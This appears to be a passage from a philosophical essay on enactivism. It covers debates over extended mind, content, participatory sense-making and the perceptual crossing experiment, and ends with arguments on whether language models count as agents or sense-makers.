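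Wheeler calls this last point a red herring. He argues that his typing counts as typing only because of how it fits into human activities, yet it plainly happens somewhere. Thompson answers that a laptop and a table have locations, but the relation of being "on top of" does not. Wheeler is more convincing here, because sense-making is an activity, and activities take place somewhere even when their boundaries are vague. The enactive case against Clark and Chalmers is stronger on the question of what makes something part of an agent.

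Clark describes brain, body and world as equal partners in a dance. In his view, the body contributes to thinking by acting, sensing and passing some of the work to the environment, and its metabolism is incidental to this role. Thompson and Stapleton reply that the body leads the dance, because only an autonomous system has a perspective from which anything can matter. They also object that Clark treats thinking as problem-solving and leaves out emotion, although brain research suggests that thinking and emotion are closely integrated.

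Thompson and Stapleton therefore distinguish tools a person merely uses from tools the body incorporates. Some insects trap a layer of air in the hairs on their abdomens and breathe through it underwater, so the air works as a gill. A blind person practised with a cane feels the ground at its tip rather than attending to the cane as an object. Thompson and Stapleton propose that an external thing can be part of a cognitive system only if it is "transparent" in this way and the body actively regulates its use. They ask how far Otto experiences his notebook as an object, and whether his sense of his own body has come to include it.

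They leave the answer to research. Otto takes the notebook out and reads it, which suggests that he is using an object. But a fluent reader hardly notices the ink and paper and goes straight to the address, so the notebook might count as transparent. The test works better for canes and artificial limbs than for writing, but it does show how the two approaches differ. Clark and Chalmers need only show that the notebook functions as memory, while an enactivist also needs to know whether it has become part of how Otto makes sense of things. Thompson sees no conflict in principle between the approaches, since an organism can incorporate parts it did not make, as people do with artificial limbs.

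### Meaning without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin disagree with Thompson from the opposite side to Wheeler. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they claim that basic minds have no content, meaning that simple organisms, and people in much of their perceiving and acting, do not represent the world in ways that can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they have no content, because they are not true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that a reliable link between a brain state and the world is not content either, and that natural selection does not make it content. In their view, content begins with language and shared social practices.

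They agree with Thompson that cognition does not begin with inner pictures, but they think that enactivists who attribute "meaning" to bacteria are reintroducing content under another name. Thompson can reply that sugar may be good or bad for a cell without the cell representing it as either. This defence is fair if sense-making means responding to what helps or harms. It is less convincing when enactivists speak of an organism interpreting its world, because an interpretation can be wrong about something.

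Another dispute concerns the free energy principle, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which systems that persist appear to minimise a quantity related to surprise. Some of its supporters say it absorbs the enactive approach. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer object in *Laying down a forking path* (2022) that the principle assumes that systems settle into a steady statistical pattern, whereas organisms have histories that can change the rules describing their behaviour. They do not claim to have proved that the two can never be reconciled.

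### The movement's standing

Embodied cognition as a whole was once a fringe movement but now has a substantial following, according to Dove (2021) in *Embodied Cognition*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Dove substantially revised in November 2026. Every area of cognitive science, from perception to social cognition, has had its embodied "make-over". This success does not necessarily extend to Thompson's thesis, since a psychologist can study how the body affects memory or language without any view about sense-making in bacteria. His biological starting point has some sympathisers outside the school. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, credits enactivists with seeing that meaning arises within a self-producing organisation, which computational theories often miss.

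Dove reports three main criticisms of the movement and notes that its supporters have answered all of them. One is that it works with a depleted conception of cognition. Thompson partly answers this by reserving the word "cognition" for a special kind of sense-making. Another is that embodied cognition offers no real replacement for computational cognitive science. Thompson is more vulnerable to this criticism, because explaining why things matter to an organism does not yet explain how a person plans a journey or does long division.

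The remaining criticism is that the 4E movement mistakes causes of cognition for parts of it. A heartbeat is necessary for doing arithmetic, but it is not a step in the calculation. Thompson and Stapleton use their transparency test to try to distinguish causes from parts in the case of tools. For the body itself, Thompson needs to prove, as Siewert asked, that the felt movement of eyes and hands is part of perceiving and does not merely make it possible.

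## Participatory sense-making: between people, and with language models

Thompson's examples of perception mostly involve one person and an object, such as a cup or a cane. In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), De Jaegher and Di Paolo asked what changes when a person meets someone else who is also making sense of the situation.

Most research on social understanding at the time relied on one of two theories. According to "theory of mind" theory, people infer what others think and want by applying something like a scientific theory of behaviour. According to simulation theory, they imagine what they would think or want in the other person's place. De Jaegher and Di Paolo objected that both theories treat the other person as a problem for an observer to solve. They called this the "Rear Window" approach, after the Hitchcock film in which a man stuck in his flat watches his neighbours and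 tries to work out what they are up to.

They accept that people sometimes understand each other in this way, but they think the ability develops out of taking part in encounters. Some of their evidence comes from a 1985 experiment by Murray and Trevarthen, in which mothers and babies interacted over a two-way video link. The babies became very upset when a recording of the mother from earlier in the session replaced the live picture. The mother's face was as expressive as before, but she was no longer responding to her baby. The babies must therefore have been doing more than reading her expressions.

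### An encounter nobody wants

Coordination by itself is common and needs little intelligence. Two pendulum clocks on the same wall can fall into step because each makes the wall vibrate slightly. People who swing pendulums by hand also tend to fall into step when they can see each other, even when they try not to.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo define social interaction more narrowly, as a coupling between at least two autonomous agents who regulate that coupling. People at a crowded bus stop warm each other, but this is not social interaction because nobody regulates the exchange of heat. The regulation must also make the encounter temporarily autonomous, so that its processes sustain one another under precarious conditions, as a cell's do. The participants must remain autonomous too, although the encounter may widen or narrow what they can do. A dance is no longer a social interaction if the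 follower stops contributing and her partner just carries her around the floor.

Their main example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but they step to the same side and are face to face again. Both correct at the same moment and block each other again. Matching sidesteps keep them face to face, and being face to face in a tight space makes another matching sidestep likely. The encounter continues although both want it to end, so their intentions do not explain why it lasts. It ends when one of them does something different, such as inviting the other to go first.

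The example fits the definition well because the sidesteps depend on the standoff. People don't dodge from side to side in an empty corridor. But the standoff is not adaptive, because it does not detect that it is about to end or act to prevent this. By Di Paolo's 2005 standard, it therefore does no sense-making of its own, and any meaning in the encounter is for the two walkers. This is compatible with the 2007 theory, which concerns how an interaction changes its participants' sense-making.

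### A pause on the line

In participatory sense-making, interacting agents coordinate how they make sense of things, which can create meanings that none of them would reach alone. De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue for this idea from the enactive view that cognition is embodied action. People make sense of things partly by moving and speaking, so when interaction coordinates their movements and speech, it can also coordinate the sense they make.

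One of their illustrations is a conversation that other researchers recorded over a video link with a short delay. A woman says that a presentation was pretty good, hears nothing for a moment, and adds, "If you're into that kind of work." Her colleague replies that he supposes someone has to do it. He may have liked the presentation as much as she did, but she takes the silence for disagreement and weakens her praise, and he then matches the weaker version. They end up with a lukewarm verdict that perhaps neither held at the start.

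A defender of the older theories can explain this example too. She misread the pause, he took her second remark at face value, and each of these steps is an inference by one person. The example shows that timing can change what people mean, but it doesn't show that their understanding is more than two individuals interpreting each other.

Charades is a better example of jointly made meaning. A player trying to mime "window" draws a square in the air, and his team guesses "box" and "picture". He adds an opening movement towards himself, and they guess "cupboard" and "wardrobe". He then pushes outwards, leans forward and looks from side to side, and someone guesses correctly. He changed the gesture in response to the wrong guesses, so his team helped to shape it. They can use it again if a later title is *A Room with a View*.

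### Perceptual crossing

Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart devised an experiment, published in full in 2009, that reduces social contact to a minimum. Two blindfolded people each move a cursor left and right along a line whose ends join up. Each feels a touch whenever their cursor meets something, and has to click when that something is the other person.

Each participant can meet three things, all the same size: the other person's cursor, an object that stays still, and a "shadow" that follows the other person's cursor at a fixed distance. The shadow moves exactly as the cursor does, and the only difference is that both people feel it when their cursors meet, while a person whose shadow is touched feels nothing.

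About 66% of participants' clicks fell on the other person, 23% on the shadow and 11% on the still object. The other person accounted for about 52% of all contacts, the shadow for 15% and the still object for 33%. Per contact, participants clicked on the shadow at least as readily as on the person. They therefore clicked on the person more often than on the shadow because they met the person more often, rather than because they could tell the two apart.

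De Jaegher and Di Paolo explain this by how people search. Someone who touches an object tends to move back and forth over it. If the object is the other person's shadow, that person feels no contact and soon moves on, and the shadow moves with them. If the two cursors meet, both people turn back towards the contact and keep finding each other, so the pair can solve a problem that neither solves alone.

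They conclude that the sense-making that solves the task happens only at the collective level. The results support this for the choice between person and shadow, but not for the task as a whole. The still object accounted for a third of contacts but only a ninth of clicks, so participants could tell on their own whether they had met something moving.

### Is interaction part of understanding?

In "Can Social Interaction Constitute Social Cognition?" (2010), De Jaegher, Di Paolo and the philosopher Shaun Gallagher distinguished three roles that an interaction might play in social cognition. It might influence social cognition, be necessary for it, or constitute it, meaning that the interaction is one of the processes that make up social cognition. They claimed that interaction does play this third role in some cases.

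Critics have argued that interaction only causes or enables social cognition. Mitchell Herschbach objected that the three authors' definitions do not clearly separate what enables a process from what forms part of it, so they too may be mistaking causes of cognition for parts of it. John Michael and Søren Overgaard, commenting on the perceptual crossing experiment, also rejected the stronger claim that interaction forms part of social cognition.

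Whether the interaction is part of social cognition depends on what "social cognition" means. If it means two people finding each other, the interaction is clearly part of it, because they do this together. That is a weak result, since few people would deny that a joint achievement has joint parts. If it means one person's recognition that someone else is there, the experiment gives little support to the constitution claim. The interaction brings the two cursors together, but the participants show no sign of recognising which contacts are with a person and which with a shadow. A convincing case would need someone who does understand the other person, and a reason to count the exchange as part of that understanding. Charades comes closer, but a critic can still say that each wrong guess gave the mimer information, which he used to plan his next gesture.

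### Three tests of agency

The theory is relevant to language models because people now talk to them every day. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) note in *Incorporating Machine-Others* that these systems can hold conversations indistinguishable on the surface from human ones, and that they have solved open problems in mathematics. By De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition, however, a conversation is a social interaction only if both parties are autonomous agents.

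In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply to language models three tests for agency that Barandiaran had developed with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde in 2009. The first, individuality, requires an agent to produce or at least sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings. People build a language model and keep it running, and its own activity does nothing to maintain it. It also isn't clear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text being processed, the network that transforms the text and the hardware it runs on.

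The test of normativity requires that an agent's standards arise from its need to keep itself going. A model has no such need, and its standards come from a loss function, a measure of error that engineers choose and use to adjust the model during training. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models can find their own mistakes when asked but not otherwise. This evidence is now weaker because, as they acknowledge, developers train models to check their work as they reason. But their argument does not depend on it, since a model that corrects itself without a reminder is still applying a standard that came from its training, like the robot that seeks its charger.

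Interactional asymmetry means that an agent is the source of its actions and regulates its own interactions with the world. A language model needs a prompt to start, which counts against it. But it also uses its own output as input, and developers can add memory, planning and tools that let it run for longer without a person. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore say that models fail this test only partially. As models do more work on their own, the case against their agency comes to depend almost entirely on individuality and normativity.

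A machine could still pass in principle, because Barandiaran and Almendros allow that an agent's identity can consist of either a metabolism or a self-sustaining network of habits. But they think present models are automata, able to carry out complicated operations without supervision but unable to define their own identity or norms. They call a chatbot a "library-that-talks". People wrote the training texts for their own purposes, so a model's output has the structure of purposeful speech, although the model has no purpose of its own.

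### Talking with a library

If models are not autonomous agents, talking with one cannot be participatory sense-making. Cuffari and colleagues accept this conclusion, but they think a chatbot differs from other tools because people bring to it the habits and expectations learned from talking to each other. They call what happens "susceptive sense-making", from the Latin *suscipere*, to take up from below. The human alone takes up the meaning of the exchange and carries it forward, since only the human has a body, a history and something at stake.

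Cuffari and colleagues think conversation with a chatbot is smoother in one way and more demanding in another. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get bored or worried, or may try to make the speaker see it differently. A chatbot can keep replying in the same tone indefinitely. Because it has no concerns of its own, it offers less of the friction through which people learn to deal with each other. But the user has to lead the conversation, supply the background and check the answers. Cuffari and colleagues hypothesize that the less friction there is, the more of this work the user has to do.

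They cite research by Rasenberg and colleagues (2026) on the chat logs of early ChatGPT users. A person who hears "I will give you the necessary files" waits for the files. ChatGPT often produced a long answer at once, and users learned to write prompts that would stop it from answering too soon. This is good evidence that users did extra work, but it may reflect the faults of early chatbots. Better models might wait for the files, which would remove much of that work. This would not affect the claim that the human alone carries the meaning, which rests on the enactive definition of autonomy and not on how well a model takes turns.

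Language models can also affect people who are not using them. Suppose an annoyed colleague would normally write a short, cold email. The recipient might notice the change in tone and call. If a chatbot drafts the email in a neutral professional style, the exchange continues without the warning that the recipient needed. The delay on the video call had the opposite effect, adding a signal that nobody had sent.

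In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) also uses enactive ideas but counts the model as a participant in making meaning, although she agrees that it has no intentions of its own. In her account, models, people and institutions continually shape one another, and meanings and values emerge from this whole process. One of her reasons is that a model's answers depend heavily on how people ask. In 2022, Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers about the importance of family when she slightly reworded the question. She concludes that researchers should not treat an answer as something already present in the model.

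Johnson's disagreement with Cuffari and colleagues is partly about the word "participate". She asks what contributes to the meanings that circulate in a society, as models clearly do, whereas Cuffari and colleagues ask for whom anything in the conversation matters. A model could participate as Johnson uses the word even if the user is the only one who makes sense of anything. A model's sensitivity to wording does not make it a partner as De Jaegher and Di Paolo define one, since it does not show that the model has any autonomy to preserve.

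### The dilemma

All of this assumes that a system can use language well without making sense of anything. The preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that enactivists can't easily assume this, because they long held that linguistic competence required the meaningful perspective of a living being. Now that language models have that competence, enactivists must accept either that models make sense of things without living bodies or that competent language use does not require sense-making.

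The preprint directly criticises a 2024 chapter by Adam Frank, Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser. According to the preprint, they maintain that no AI system comes close to realising relevance, which roughly means grasping what matters in a situation. The preprint replies that this view was convincing largely because earlier AI failed, especially at common sense, and that language models have overcome that problem in practice. It adds that enactivists can't simply say that models are competent without making sense of anything, because if a machine can talk fluently without lived experience, it is harder to maintain that human thinking is intertwined with such experience. The preprint therefore recommends accepting language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a technological form of embodiment.

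If models make sense of things without having to keep themselves in existence, enactivists need a different explanation of why anything matters to a sense-maker, and it would have to apply to bacteria as well as to chatbots. Thompson holds that a mind with no living parts would have to maintain itself and generate its own norms, and fluent speech does not show that a system does either.

Other enactivists can accept that a model's fluency does not require sense-making by the model, while arguing that it depends on sense-making by people. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs take the models' success to show how strongly patterned human language is, not that the models understand it. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt separates a remark's context, the wider human activity it belongs to, from its "co-text",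 the text around it. Models process only co-text, but people wrote that text while making sense of their lives, so its patterns can make up remarkably well for the missing context.

This is a good answer to the charge that fluent machines make lived experience irrelevant to language, because a model that learned from the writing of living people is no evidence that language could have arisen without them. It explains less well what models do now. A proof of an open problem is not in the training text, and developers also train models on reasoning generated by other models. Durt's account can still trace the concepts in such a proof to human mathematicians, but it doesn't explain how the model found a combination of them that the mathematicians had missed.

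Birhane and McGann (2024) question whether language models have linguistic competence. They argue that claims of such competence rest on two unfounded assumptions: that a language is a complete thing with essential features to model, and that data can capture all of it. In their enactive view, language is something people do together, with their bodies and at some risk to themselves, and a record of what they wrote leaves much of this out. They are right to distinguish a conversation from its transcript. But their argument avoids the dilemma only by excluding most of what models can do, such as explaining a joke or translating a letter, from "language" in the full sense. Enactivists who argue this way still have to explain what sense-making contributes when a person does these tasks, given that a model can do them without it.
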